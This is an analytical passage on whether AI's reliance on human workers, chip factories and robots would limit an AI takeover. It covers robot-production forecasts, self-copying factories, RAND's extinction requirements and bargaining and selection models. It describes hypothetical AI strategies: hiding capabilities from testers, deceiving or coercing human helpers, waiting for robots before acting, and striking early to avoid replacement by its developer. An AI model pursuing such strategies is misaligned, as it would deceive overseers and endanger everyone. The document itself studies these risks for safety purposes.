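Lee thinks the step from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots would take 10 to 20 years. Denain and Rivière's figures imply that factories would have made 100 million humanoids about 6 to 12 years after the jump in demand. If factories make 10 million a year at the end of 2030 and the rate doubles every year, they pass that total around the end of 2033. If they make 1.5 million a year at the end of 2030 and the rate doubles every two years, they pass it in early 2040. Lee's 10 years therefore looks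 reasonable, and his 20 years rather slow.

So factories can't explain most of the 40-year gap between the two forecasts. The gap depends much more on when somebody develops a robot worth making in such numbers. On the faster schedule, a capable and durable robot would have to exist by about 2030 for 100 million of them to be built by 2036, Cotra's ten-year date. If AI needed only ten million, the robot could come about two years later.

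### Can AI learn the chip engineers' jobs?

Even good robots would need the practical knowledge that human workers have. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears while the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine.

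Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on this work before anyone disappears, because automating it is profitable. Cotra adds that AI may become such a good learner that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error.

Lee questioned whether profit would drive companies to automate chip factories, since removing the workers would save their salaries but might not make chips much faster. Cotra and Collier answered that the profit would come from building more factories. AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make, and a shortage of trained staff is one obstacle to expansion. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable but wondered whether the shortage was of labour or expertise.

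Leading chip factories seem to have a strong profit motive to automate. But as Collier pointed out, AI also depends on thousands of obscure components further up the supply chain, whose makers have less reason to do so. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle this work. She compares them to language models, which learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time because their training covered all of them. The comparison is reasonable, but language models learned from text that people had already written, and nobody has a comparable record of maintenance workers' tacit knowledge.

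### Robots that build robots

Economic growth could speed all this up. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that its authors call rough, describes three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human labour. The note estimates that AI could double workers' productivity by coaching them and triple firms' productivity by organising them better. It adds another factor of two because people whose office jobs AI has taken could move to manual work. The three factors multiply to 12, which the note rounds to 10. Some of this may be double counting, since well-run firms partly owe their results to better workers. This stage would also increase AI's dependence on manual labour, because more people would be doing physical work.

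In the second stage, robots and automated factories replace those workers and build more of themselves. The last doubling of the world's robots took six years. Forethought tries two ways of estimating how fast the doubling could be once AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies:

1. *Compare what factories produce with what they cost.* In 2022, American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The note prints billions, evidently by mistake.) If all of that output were new factories and machines, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI could shorten this to a year or less.
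2. *Ask how soon a robot pays for itself.* An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, and twice as well as the average person, would earn six times as much, or $240,000. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months. New factories add to the cost, especially if they have to be built in a hurry, which raises the estimate to one or two years. Cheap AI labour then brings it back to about one.

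Both estimates leave out important costs. The first covers only manufacturing, but a growing robot economy also needs more mines and power stations, which require more capital than factories do for each dollar of value they add. Neither estimate subtracts the machines that wear out, and a robot that lasted only a month would not earn enough to pay for its replacement.

The third stage is nanotechnology. Small things can copy themselves faster than large ones. Populations of some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks, so Forethought thinks populations of very small machines might eventually double in days or weeks.

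Growth would speed up along the way because manufacturers get better with practice. The note expects the robot population to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. Suppose it takes three doublings. If each of the first three takes a year, each of the next three takes six months, the next three take three months each, and so on. The total is

3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 years

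In general, the doubling times add up to twice the initial doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings it takes for growth to become twice as fast. The number of humanoids would become infinite after six years, so physical limits must stop the growth earlier. Forethought puts the limit at about 100 trillion humanoids, if they ran on 5 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. That is only about 30 doublings from 100,000.

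The first six doublings take up three-quarters of the six years, so the result depends heavily on the initial speed. The note's main text suggests about a year per doubling at first, but its appendix ends with "a few years". If the first doublings take three years each, the total is 18 years instead of six. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within roughly that time at less than 10 percent.

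### The parts a factory can't make for itself

A robot economy can double without people only if it has closure. In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group designed a factory for the Moon that would copy itself using lunar soil and sunlight. Its report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, describes a 100-tonne "seed" that would build a duplicate in about a year. To assess closure, the group asked whether the factory could make every kind of part it needs, make enough of each, and make them fast enough. The pruning procedure for autocatalytic sets checks only the first condition.

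The NASA group didn't expect complete closure at the start. It considered factories that make 90 to 96 percent of their own mass and import the rest from Earth as "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics and precision bearings. At 96 percent, a 100-tonne factory needs four tonnes of imports to make its first copy. After ten doublings there would be 1,024 factories, and doubling them again would take about 4,100 tonnes of imports. The factories still couldn't grow without Earth, and the imports would be just as hard to make. A factory can therefore make nearly all of its own mass and still depend completely on a few light components.

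A later plan for lunar industry also leaves electronics until last. As Jack Clark summarises in his newsletter, the industry would develop through six generations of machines. The first would make gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics and solar cells. Later ones would add plastics, rubber and more chemicals, and only the sixth would make all the materials and electronics it needs. The planners thought this would take a few decades.

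Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, applies the same reasoning to AI. He describes, for example, a machine industry on Mars that at first imports precision components, tools and spare parts, and gradually starts to make them. Its dependence on people would be "neither binary nor permanent". He estimates that the transition would take several decades to a century, assuming much better robots and planning than today's.

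This gradual decline is compatible with the six-function model, in which closure arrived all at once, because a machine industry can need less and less human help for decades and still be unable to keep running without any.

The timescales for space don't apply directly to Earth, where AI could skip most of the construction by using existing mines, chip factories and power stations. But people designed those facilities for human crews, and their supply chains are far more complicated than anyone would choose for a self-copying factory.

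### Does fast software bring fast machines?

In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra separates cognitive from physical automation and defines three milestones for any sector. At *adequacy*, machines can barely keep some production going without people. At *parity*, removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the people. At *supremacy*, removing the people would increase output, as it would in a chess team of a person and a computer. Farming hasn't reached even adequacy, because tractors and harvesters produce nothing without people.

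She applies these milestones to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, factories and power plants. She thinks AI research is close to adequacy and wouldn't be totally shocked if it had already got there. Parity might follow a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. She argues that the resulting AI could learn physical skills from far less data, so automating production would mainly require making enough robots and putting AI in enough places. She also doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

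Some evidence supports this. Denain and Rivière note that better software has often made up for crude robot hardware. For instance, the robotics company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers. AI could also help design better hands and gears.

But faster thinking speeds up only part of the work. Suppose a durable robot hand takes three years to develop, with one year of design and two years of wear tests. If AI does the design work 100 times faster, the total falls to just over two years. Engineers can shorten wear tests by using heavier loads, and AI might learn more from each test, but a fault that appears after a year of normal use is hard to find in a week. Forethought also expects physical automation to start later and go more slowly than cognitive automation. Data about physical tasks are expensive to collect, and a company can run millions of copies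 of a new AI model at once but would need years to build millions of robots.

Lee argues that physical progress will be slow because it has been slow in the past. About six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunch. They worked well, and he expected them to spread everywhere, but they still haven't. Waymo's self-driving software could handle 99 percent of situations ten years ago, but it was very hard to predict how long reaching 99.99 percent would take.

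These cases are weaker evidence about AI's own supply chain. Lee suspects that low profits were part of the reason delivery robots spread slowly, while AI companies would pay a great deal for more chips. Robots inside a private factory also wouldn't need the permission that self-driving cars need to use public roads. The AI available in those years was also much less capable. But worn gears and the last 1 percent of unusual situations would be as much of a problem for a robot in a chip factory as for one on a pavement.

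Cotra and Lee largely agree on what would change their minds. Both would watch how many humanoid robots companies build and how capable the robots are. Cotra also wants a graph of how quickly robot hands improve, and Lee pays particular attention to cost and ease of repair. Cotra would count any robot that takes over a task in the AI supply chain as progress, however specialised it is. But if robotics advanced rapidly and companies still built few humanoids, Lee would take that as a sign that people will remain essential.

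Tesla's schedule allows an early test of Lee's and Cotra's estimates. Musk expects to solve the problems with Optimus's hands, durability and AI by around the end of 2027, and EconoTimes' *Tesla's Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* gives about the same date for large-scale production. If outside customers then find that the robots can work for months on unfamiliar tasks without repairs, Lee's 50 years will look much too long. If the robots still do one programmed task each and keep breaking their fingers, Cotra's ten years will be harder to defend, even if the AI in data centres is very good by then.

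## Could an AI that depends on people take over?

An AI that depends on people could still take control of them, just as human rulers have always depended on farmers, soldiers and engineers. "Takeover" here means AI systems gaining control over humanity's future against people's will, whether or not people survive. Dependence is a serious obstacle mainly to a takeover in which AI kills everyone before it can replace them.

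### Would killing everyone be suicide?

In *AGI ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) gave 43 reasons to expect artificial general intelligence to be lethal. He wrote that losing a conflict with a very capable AI looks at least as deadly as a scenario in which everybody on Earth "suddenly falls over dead within the same second".

A post on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group, replied that people could lose such a conflict without the AI winning it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

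1. The AI has long-term goals and must keep running to pursue them.
2. To keep running, it needs electricity, spare parts and eventually new chips.
3. People currently do essential work in supplying all of these.
4. If everyone died, the AI would therefore stop too, unless it could take over their work in time.
5. It can't be confident of doing that work until it has tried.

An AI that killed everyone in something like today's economy would probably doom itself, so one with long-term goals would have strong reason not to try.

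The third premise is true today. The post gives GPUs a lifetime of five to seven years, which seems somewhat short, since at measured failure rates half of them would still work after 8 to 17 years. But this hardly affects the argument, because the power would go off much sooner.

In support of the fifth premise, AI Impacts notes that even robots with perfect hands would have to learn the work, since most people have good hands and still can't run a chip factory. It also argues that people would notice an AI practising chipmaking much more easily than an AI lying about its goals. That is true of secret practice, but companies may well give AI this practice openly because automation is profitable.

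The fourth premise is the most disputed. Yudkowsky expected a sufficiently capable AI to get around human infrastructure easily and build up its own capabilities. If it did so before everyone died, their deaths would not stop it. He and AI Impacts may therefore be describing different times, before and after the AI has a replacement for human industry.

A commenter on the post agreed that an AI would need people for more than zero days. But the commenter thought the post exaggerated the AI's difficulties because it was written without a serious attempt to solve them from the AI's point of view.

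### One chip, one solar panel and two robots

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, did try to solve them, in an online exchange with a critic who had made a similar argument. Byrnes imagined that everyone drops dead and leaves behind an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on one chip connected to a solar panel and controls two robots. Each time the robots salvage another chip and panel, the AI can start another copy of itself. They can also build more robots from salvaged parts and repair one another.

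Byrnes agreed that the AI would need a long time to learn to run a chip industry, but he thought it would have that time. Solar cells can work for 30 years, he noted, and GPUs might last for decades if the AI kept them cool and free of dust. Students have built fingerless robots for about $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal under remote control.

Byrnes also thought an AI could manage with a far simpler chip industry than ours. Instead of EUV lithography, it could use electron-beam machines, which draw patterns with a narrow beam. According to him, these machines can make finer details and are vastly easier to build, but they are very slow. An AI with no competitors might make up for this by filling square kilometres of warehouses with millions of them, which no company would do.

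The critic answered that the power grid would collapse within days and that generators and robots would fail within weeks or months without the industry that supports them. Byrnes replied that he had included the solar panel so that the AI wouldn't need a grid. Many home solar systems shut down when the grid fails, but he thought a resourceful engineer could get around this with car batteries and other common parts. The critic had missed the solar panel and conceded that an AI with its own power could rebuild, though slowly and painfully.

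That concession leaves open whether the rebuilding would succeed before the salvaged equipment wore out. The critic expected the first dangerous AI to need more computing power than Byrnes assumed, which would greatly increase the number of solar panels required. A 400-watt panel produces perhaps 80 watts on average, because of nights and clouds. A GPU that draws a kilowatt, including its cooling, would need about 13 panels and some batteries. One of Nvidia's 72-GPU cabinets would need at least 1,250 panels, so the robots would have to take over a small solar farm and keep it working.

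A bigger uncertainty is whether the robots could maintain one another. The humanoid robots of 2026 mostly do narrow tasks under supervision. A cheap robot body can do simple household work, such as cooking a meal under human control, but that doesn't show that one robot could replace seized motors in others hundreds of times, using parts from a scrapyard. If the robots broke down faster than they could repair and replace one another, their number would shrink however good the AI was at planning.

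If the robots could keep up, the AI would have decades to restart chipmaking. At failure rates of 4 to 9 percent per year, a tenth of today's AI chips would still work after 26 to 58 years, and chips in dry storage might last longer. Lee guesses that even people might need decades to restart the industry without its current workers. An AI would start with far fewer workers, though it could use Byrnes's simpler methods. The critic had earlier guessed that AIs that disrupted civilisation before automating it might be unable to produce robots for at least 300 to 3,000 years. On that timescale, the chips would fail long before the factories were ready.

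With the AI and robots of 2026, an AI that killed everyone would almost certainly destroy itself too. The argument for this depends mostly on the lack of robots that can maintain themselves, so better robots would weaken it. Grid failure alone doesn't prove it, since an AI might survive on solar power.

### RAND's four requirements

RAND, an American research organisation, reached a similar condition by a different method. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer describes a 2025 study by a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician. They tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and they counted only the death of every human being as extinction.

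RAND researchers examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes their conclusions. They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. They couldn't determine whether disease was a likely extinction risk, but they couldn't rule it out. They judged that changing the climate could in principle cause extinction, although it was unclear how AI would play a key role.

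In every case, the team concluded, the attempt would fail unless the AI had all of the following:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they would help and not notice in time
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers

The last requirement exists because people are numerous and live almost everywhere. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of them would leave more than 800,000 alive, so the AI would have to act again after society had collapsed. By then, the researchers wrote, the infrastructure AI currently relies on "would almost certainly shut down".

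A rough calculation supports them. If 50 million people now do the work that AI needs, and they died at the same rate as everyone else, about 5,000 would survive. They would be scattered around the world, with no working transport and more urgent things to do than maintain data centres. The AI would therefore lose the workers it needs long before the last people died.

The list is a judgement based on three scenarios, and a different scenario might not need all four abilities. For example, an AI that destroyed humanity as a side effect of some other project wouldn't need extinction as its objective. The maintenance requirement is harder to avoid if the AI has to stay active until the end.

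### Control without mass killing

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) objects that the study started from the wrong kind of event. Those who seize power seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands surrendered to Germany in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 percent of the country's population of 9 million. The Observatory argues that once an AI had control, it could cause human extinction by any means and at any later time.

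The comparison makes taking control look too easy, because a German army had already invaded and could carry out its threats. An AI would need a comparable means of enforcement, such as robots, weapons or loyal people. But the example does show that a conqueror can leave almost the whole workforce in place. An AI would therefore have to meet RAND's fourth requirement to complete an extinction, but not to take control.

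The effect of dependence varies with the kind of scenario:

| Scenario | Effect of AI's dependence on people |
|---|---|
| AI suddenly kills everyone in today's economy | Rules out lasting AI control, unless robots can rebuild from salvage |
| AI takes control and keeps people working | Leaves it possible |
| AI waits until robots have replaced people | Delays it |
| AI acts recklessly or doesn't value its own survival | Leaves the disaster possible, but the AI stops too |

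Byrnes and his critic came close to agreeing about the second scenario. Byrnes suggested that an AI could hire, bribe, persuade, threaten or trick people into doing what it wanted. He asked why it couldn't become a dictator the way Stalin did, without superhuman abilities. The critic replied that Stalin had needed years, had started from a powerful party office and had relied on allies. Stalin also took over a working state rather than building an economy from nothing. The critic expected a successful AI takeover to look much like Stalin's rise.

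Rulers can depend on people without obeying them because they need the group but can reward or punish each member separately. A technician who refuses to repair a transformer may lose their job, or suffer worse, while somebody else repairs it. The technician may not know who is ultimately giving the orders. Electricity workers do much the same job whether a government, a company or an AI controls the data centre they supply.

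People could also lose control gradually. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) reports that Benjamin Boudreaux and Alvin Moon, who also worked on the extinction study, have modelled how AI could erode human agency over time. Everyone could keep their jobs during such a change, so the machines would still be maintained.

AI Impacts considers whether an AI could enslave or persuade the people it needs until it has learned their skills. AI Impacts accepts that this could work, but only if all the relevant people cooperate, and thinks this would be much harder to achieve than persuading a smaller, less scattered group.

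### A million helpers or a thousand

How hard it is to keep people working depends heavily on how many the AI needs. Suppose every helper knows about the takeover and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of exposing it or sabotaging the AI. With a thousand helpers, there is a 37 percent chance that nobody does so in the first year. With a million helpers, about a thousand would do so that year.

This assumes the helpers decide independently and know what they are helping with. A ruler who frightens people into silence would face fewer defectors, while a strike or revolt that spread between groups would produce many more. An AI could also hide its role from nearly all of a million ordinary employees. It might then need to deceive or win over only the people who give them instructions.

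The cost of hiring people is a smaller obstacle than one might expect. An AI that controlled a large company could easily afford to pay a thousand workers $1 million each, for a total of $1 billion. It might also be able to pay a million workers $50,000 a year, which would cost $50 billion.

An AI that depended on a million workers spread over many countries would have to keep a much larger society going. The workers would need farms, hospitals, transport and schools to train their successors, and the people who provide these things would need others in turn. A thousand workers in a few places could live on stored food and equipment for years, although the AI would still have to find successors as they aged.

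The number of people an AI needs also affects how safe everyone else would be. If it needed a million specialists, about one in 8,000 people, its dependence would make most other people safer indirectly, because those specialists rely on a large economy. If it needed only a thousand, and they could live on stored supplies, its dependence would give it almost no reason to keep the other eight billion people alive. Most people could therefore lose this protection before AI became fully self-sufficient.

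If the remaining jobs were at mines and power lines on every continent, a thousand helpers couldn't do them from a few guarded sites. Having the work spread so widely could protect people even if it took few workers.

### Waiting for the robots

An AI that depends on people could wait for them to automate the work it needs them to do. Companies are already trying to automate factories, and forecasts of when AI could do without people range from about ten years to fifty or more. If the AI seemed helpful until then, it could practise that work openly. As AI Impacts says, people would notice, but they might see it as good business.

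Yudkowsky has since co-written a story with Nate Soares in which people disappear in stages. SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* summarises this scenario from their book. A disease kills a tenth of humanity within six months, and the shortage of workers ends all resistance to automation. Factories then build humanoid robots to replace the dead, making more as more people die.

The AI in this story avoids the suicide problem by keeping enough workers alive until it has replacements. Whether a real economy could cope depends on who died and how the survivors reacted. Britain's electricity stayed on during the first Covid lockdown, when economic output fell by about a fifth, so the grid can survive a large loss of work. But people chose which work to suspend during the lockdown, while random deaths could remove most of a small, essential crew.

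The AI could take over robots that belong to people. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that millions of robots might be one software update away from serving an AI-enabled adversary. People could spend years building a robot workforce for ordinary commercial reasons, then lose control of it to the AI in a short time.

They add that skilled people might be scarce in a crisis if robots had taken over most repairs. The delay could therefore weaken people as well as strengthen the AI. They propose, among other measures, favouring specialised robots over general-purpose ones. This would probably help, since a machine that can only stack boxes is of little use in a power station. But they see few, if any, comprehensive ways to restrict risky combinations of abilities without harming economic competitiveness.

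The AI might not have to wait until robots had replaced every crew. In the six-function model, an AI that lacked only the chipmakers could run for 736 days without people. If it was confident of learning chipmaking within two years, it could act before it was self-sufficient, and people would be no safer if that confidence was misplaced.

Waiting has risks for the AI, too. People might discover its plans, or its developer might replace it with a newer model that has different goals. An AI that expected either could act early despite a high chance of failure.

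### When both sides lose

An AI's dependence on people deters it from killing them only if waiting gives it a better chance of achieving its goals. Suppose an AI has a 5 percent chance of surviving without people. If it has a 50 percent chance of achieving its goals by waiting, it does better to wait. But if it expects its developer to replace it next week, waiting may offer only a 1 percent chance, and killing everyone would give it better odds.

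An AI might also fail to foresee that it needed people, or have a goal that didn't require it to survive. It might also be following the instructions of a person who wanted destruction. AI Impacts acknowledges that an AI could kill both humanity and itself, and compares this to human murder-suicide. It considers this less of a problem than killing to gain power, since an AI without long-term goals also has less reason to seek control. That seems right about how often an AI would have such a motive, but it wouldn't protect people from the rare system that did.

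The AI would not have to survive until the damage was complete. The October 2026 analysis *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, by Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki, notes that a single action could start a cascade that continues through existing dependencies without further help from AI. The AI's own data centres might be among the first things to fail.

The Sienickis don't treat every such cascade as the end of humanity. They trace a possible disaster step by step and ask what could stop it at each point, a method they call failure-mode analysis. They distinguish three permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a permanent loss of people's influence over their future. Anyone who claims that a cascade would lead to one of these has to explain what starts it, how it spreads, why the safeguards fail and why the survivors could never recover.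 Showing that a power cut can spread, or that a disruption would last a very long time, doesn't establish that recovery is impossible.

They express the total risk as

P(permanent outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − *Q*) + P(permanent outcome without a catastrophe)

*Q* is the chance of avoiding all three outcomes after a catastrophe. The paper gives no estimates, so the numbers here are invented to illustrate the formula. If the chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent and *Q* is 95 percent, the first part is 0.5 percent. If the chance of people permanently losing control without a catastrophe is 2 percent, the total is 2.5 percent, most of it from the second part.

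AI's dependence on people should raise *Q*, because an AI that has lost its electricity can't stop survivors from rebuilding. This dependence does much less to reduce the second part, in which the economy keeps running and people keep maintaining the machines while they lose influence.

A catastrophe could also occur without any AI trying to take over. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, considers harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks, accidents and unemployment. Each might be manageable alone, but together they could do far more damage than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Bales assumes that people and their institutions still hold power, so even AI's complete dependence on people would not make them safer. Bales argues that the scenario is plausible enough to deserve study, but does not argue that it is likely.

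## Does dependence give people leverage, and how long would it last?

Uber needed human drivers to make money while it was trying to build driverless cars, and the drivers kept driving. A commenter gave this example in reply to the forum post *The AI apocalypse myth*, which claims that AIs would be committing mass suicide if they killed the people they depend on. Uber's need for drivers didn't stop it from trying to replace them or give them much say in its research plans.

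People have leverage over AI only if they can change how AI systems or their operators behave by withholding something those systems or operators need. To use that leverage, people have to notice that they need to act, agree to do so, be able to withhold the input, and accept the resulting harm to themselves.

### What it takes to withhold something

People may not notice in time how little AI still needs them. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, analyses a game in which people would halt a highly capable AI if they recognised it. If an AI loses little by hiding its capability and tests rarely catch the deception, every highly capable AI does better by appearing weaker. This holds even for an AI with good intentions, as long as it values continuing to operate. An AI might likewise hide that it could run a power station without its crew.

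Agreement among suppliers matters most when several groups can supply the same thing. Mohseni shows that if they compete, they get no more than they would if bargaining failed, however badly the AI needs the input. They have to act together to do better. Suppose any one of ten groups of technicians can do a job, and each group has a 90 percent chance of holding out. If they decide independently, there is only a 35 percent chance that all ten hold out.

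Some people can withhold knowledge as well as labour. Harvard's D3 research institute suggests that the workers whose expertise companies most need to put into AI systems may strategically withhold it. The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, reports that Ford rehired veteran engineers after failures in its AI systems. But an employer may find the same knowledge in other people. When the American engineers left the chipmaker YMTC, it seems to have found what it needed among its own engineers.

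Harm to other services is often the largest obstacle to using this leverage, because the same power grid serves data centres and hospitals. In the six-function model, losing the power crew stops the AI in five days, but it also stops everything else. Losing the data-centre crew takes 30 days to stop the AI and leaves the other five functions running, so that crew is a much better target for a strike or a government order. This advantage shrinks as hospitals, banks and power companies come to rely on AI.

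Mohseni also works out how much people could bargain for if the AI didn't care about them at all. Let *θ* be the share of its full output that the AI could produce without people, and *γ* the share that people could destroy if bargaining broke down. The largest share of all resources that the AI would rather concede than lose their cooperation is

1 − *θ* + *γ*

Suppose the AI could produce 60 percent of its output alone and people could destroy 10 percent. The AI would then concede up to half of all resources. If people need 30 percent to be as well off as they were before AI, a deal could give them enough. Once the AI can produce 90 percent alone, it would concede at most 20 percent, which is less than people need.

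Even when a good deal is possible, an AI with a strong bargaining position might give people only enough to keep them working. People's power to do damage also shrinks relative to a growing AI economy. If the economy's output rises tenfold and people can still destroy only the same amount, the share they can destroy, *γ*, falls from 10 percent to 1 percent.

The formula assumes that whatever people keep is lost to the AI. Mohseni accepts that people would be no worse off if an AI could get everything it wanted without touching what they have. So losing leverage doesn't always harm people, but it leaves them relying on the AI's goals.

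### The silicon leash

*The Silicon Leash*, an online essay, argues that even a superintelligent AI would depend on human chipmaking for at least 10 to 20 years. ASML needed 17 years to develop the machines that print the finest circuits, and a leading chip factory costs $20–40 billion and takes three to five years to build. The essay also argues that chipmaking depends on tacit knowledge. TSMC and Samsung use the same ASML machines and have similar research budgets, but in 2025 more than 90 percent of TSMC's most advanced chips worked, compared with about half of Samsung's. An AI that took over by force would lose the cooperation of the engineers who have this knowledge.

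The essay argues that people couldn't safely end their relationship with AI either. It predicts that AI will automate office work long before factory work, and that the resulting mass unemployment will cut spending on chips. World chip sales were $656 billion in 2024, and the essay estimates that the industry needs at least $300 billion a year to survive. In its scenario, spending falls to $334 billion by 2035, even with a basic income for everyone. People and AI would then need a deal to keep the factories open.

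The essay is right that AI now depends on these factories and their staff. But its 10 to 20 years is roughly how long it would take to replace them without human cooperation. Companies are already automating chipmaking with their engineers' help, so much of that time could pass before any conflict began. The comparison with Samsung also supports a weaker conclusion than the essay draws. If only half the chips work, a factory's useful output falls by about half, which an AI without competitors might accept. (Samsung has thousands of skilled engineers, however, and a factory with none would do far worse.)

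A chip embargo also acts slowly. In the six-function model, the AI lasts about four years without new chips if people still do all the other work. Half of today's real chips might last 8 to 17 years with power and cooling. An embargo would immediately pressure a company racing its competitors, because it would stop the company from growing, but it would put much less pressure on an AI that already had enough chips for its purposes.

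Agreeing on an embargo would be easier than organising millions of workers, since a few companies and governments control the main chokepoints. They could also limit the harm to everyone else by withholding only AI chips, as American export controls try to do. But each company profits from selling, and the companies and their governments would hold the leverage, not the public.

The predicted collapse in demand is much more speculative. It depends on guesses, such as the essay's assumption that chipmakers would receive only 1 percent of what people spend from a basic income. So far, TSMC's record profit suggests that demand for AI chips has grown. A collapse would give people a reason to cooperate with AI, but it would also make their threat to stop cooperating less believable, because they would be ruined too.

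### Helping people as insurance

People could also influence AI through repairs. Lo and Zhao model *lineages* of AI systems, which are families of copies that share weights and infrastructure. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment and lasts about three months to a year. In each generation, a copy either uses some of its resources to help people or uses all of them to make more copies.

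Sometimes a shared failure hits every copy in a lineage at once, and people then restore some of the copies, favouring those that helped them. Helping slows a lineage's growth in normal times but makes its copies more likely to return after a failure. Because growth compounds, losing every copy even once wipes out all earlier growth. This happens to a lineage with no helpers at the first shared failure if it can't repair itself and people restore only helpful copies.

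No copy has to understand any of this. Lineages with the right mixture of behaviour simply outgrow the others. If people offer no reward except restoration, the share of helpful behaviour that grows fastest is

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)(*h*A/*h*H)/*r*

A result below 0 counts as 0, and one above 1 counts as 1. The symbols mean:

- *p*: the chance of a shared failure in one generation
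- *c*: the fraction of a copy's resources that helping costs
- *s*: the chance that people restore a helpful copy after a failure (they restore an unhelpful one with chance 1 − *s*)
- *r*: the difference between those two chances, 2*s* − 1
- *h*A: the lineage's capacity to restore its own copies
- *h*H: the capacity people add for each copy they choose to restore

The first term is the value of the insurance. We subtract the second term to account for help that reaches unhelpful copies anyway, and the third to account for the lineage's ability to repair itself.

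Suppose 2 percent of generations suffer a shared failure, helping uses 5 percent of a copy's resources, and people restore helpful copies 90 percent of the time. Then *r* is 0.8. If the AI can't restore itself at all, the formula gives 0.40 − 0.12, so about 28 percent of behaviour is helpful. That share falls as the AI gets better at repairing itself, and reaches zero once its capacity for self-repair is about 23 percent of people's capacity to repair it. At that point the AI still benefits from human repairs, but helping people no longer gives a lineage any advantage.

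People also have to judge accurately which copies helped. With the same failure rate and cost, selection does not favour any helpful behaviour if *s* is below about 78 percent, even when the AI depends completely on people.

The result depends on the copies acting independently, so that a lineage can contain both helpers and non-helpers. Lo and Zhao also consider lineages whose copies all do the same thing in each generation. With the numbers above, selection then favours no helping at all. Copies of one model share weights and often behave alike, so the 28 percent figure may be too optimistic.

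Rewards in normal times can work much better than repairs after a failure. In the same example, if people gave the copies they favoured extra resources worth 6.25 percent of a copy's normal output, the expected gain from helping would make up for the loss, and selection would favour helping all the time.

### How the incentive disappears

An AI lineage might put resources into its own repairs. In the example, a copy that uses 5 percent of its resources for helping raises its expected restoration by 80 percent of what people can provide. If using the same amount for self-repair raises it more, selection replaces helping with self-repair completely. The switch is abrupt in the model because a lineage does best by relying entirely on whichever option gives more restoration for the same resources.

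Growth in the AI population can have the same effect without any new technology. If people can make only a fixed number of repairs, more copies mean less human help for each. If the AI's own repair capacity starts at 5 percent of human repair capacity, the AI population has to grow only about 4.5 times for that ratio to reach 23 percent.

People may also stop checking which AI systems help them. Checking takes effort, but everyone benefits from helpful AI, including people who don't check. In the model, people who don't check replace those who do, unless the checkers keep enough of the benefit for themselves and enough people already check. The model leaves out taxes, which real institutions could use to spread the cost of checking.

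Even when selection favours some help, that help may not be enough. Suppose helpful behaviour benefits people as much as unhelpful behaviour harms them, and AI's influence keeps growing with its numbers. At least half of AI behaviour would have to be helpful for people to survive, so 28 percent would be too little. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of parameters from ranges they chose for illustration. With no rewards and no self-repair, there was enough helpful behaviour in only 2.4 percent of them. With rewards worth 20 percent of normal output, the figure rose to 36.4 percent. Nobody has measured the parameters, so these percentages are not real-world probabilities.

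### Could a dependent AI eliminate people?

In the same model, an AI population that depends entirely on people to restore it cannot drive the human population to zero. As the number of people falls, they can repair less, so the next shared failure does more damage to the AI. With fewer AI systems left to harm them, people recover. In one simulation, the AI population then grows back along with the people who repair it, and the cycle starts again.

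The result needs several assumptions:

- The AI has no capacity at all to restore itself.
- People's capacity to restore it falls to zero as their number does.
- The human population would grow if AI left it alone.
- AI's effect on human growth has an upper limit and weakens as AI becomes scarcer relative to people.
- Shared failures keep happening at random.

These assumptions describe slow competition between two populations. A single attack that killed everyone in a week would end before the next failure weakened the AI. The model also treats population as a continuous number that can fall very low and recover, whereas a few hundred scattered survivors might die out by chance. So the result is some evidence that dependence limits gradual harm, but it doesn't rule out a catastrophe.

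If AI can partly restore itself, the protection may fail. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations with the same starting point but different random failures. In 52 percent of them, helpful behaviour reached the level people needed within ten human generations. Early failures helped, because they slowed the AI population while the human one grew.

### Being needed less

People have influence over governments and companies partly because those institutions need them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this need protects people even where they have little formal power. A government needs workers to tax and soldiers who will follow orders, but citizens can strike or revolt, and soldiers and police can refuse orders. The essay *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* describes this as a veto that people exercise by withdrawing their contribution.

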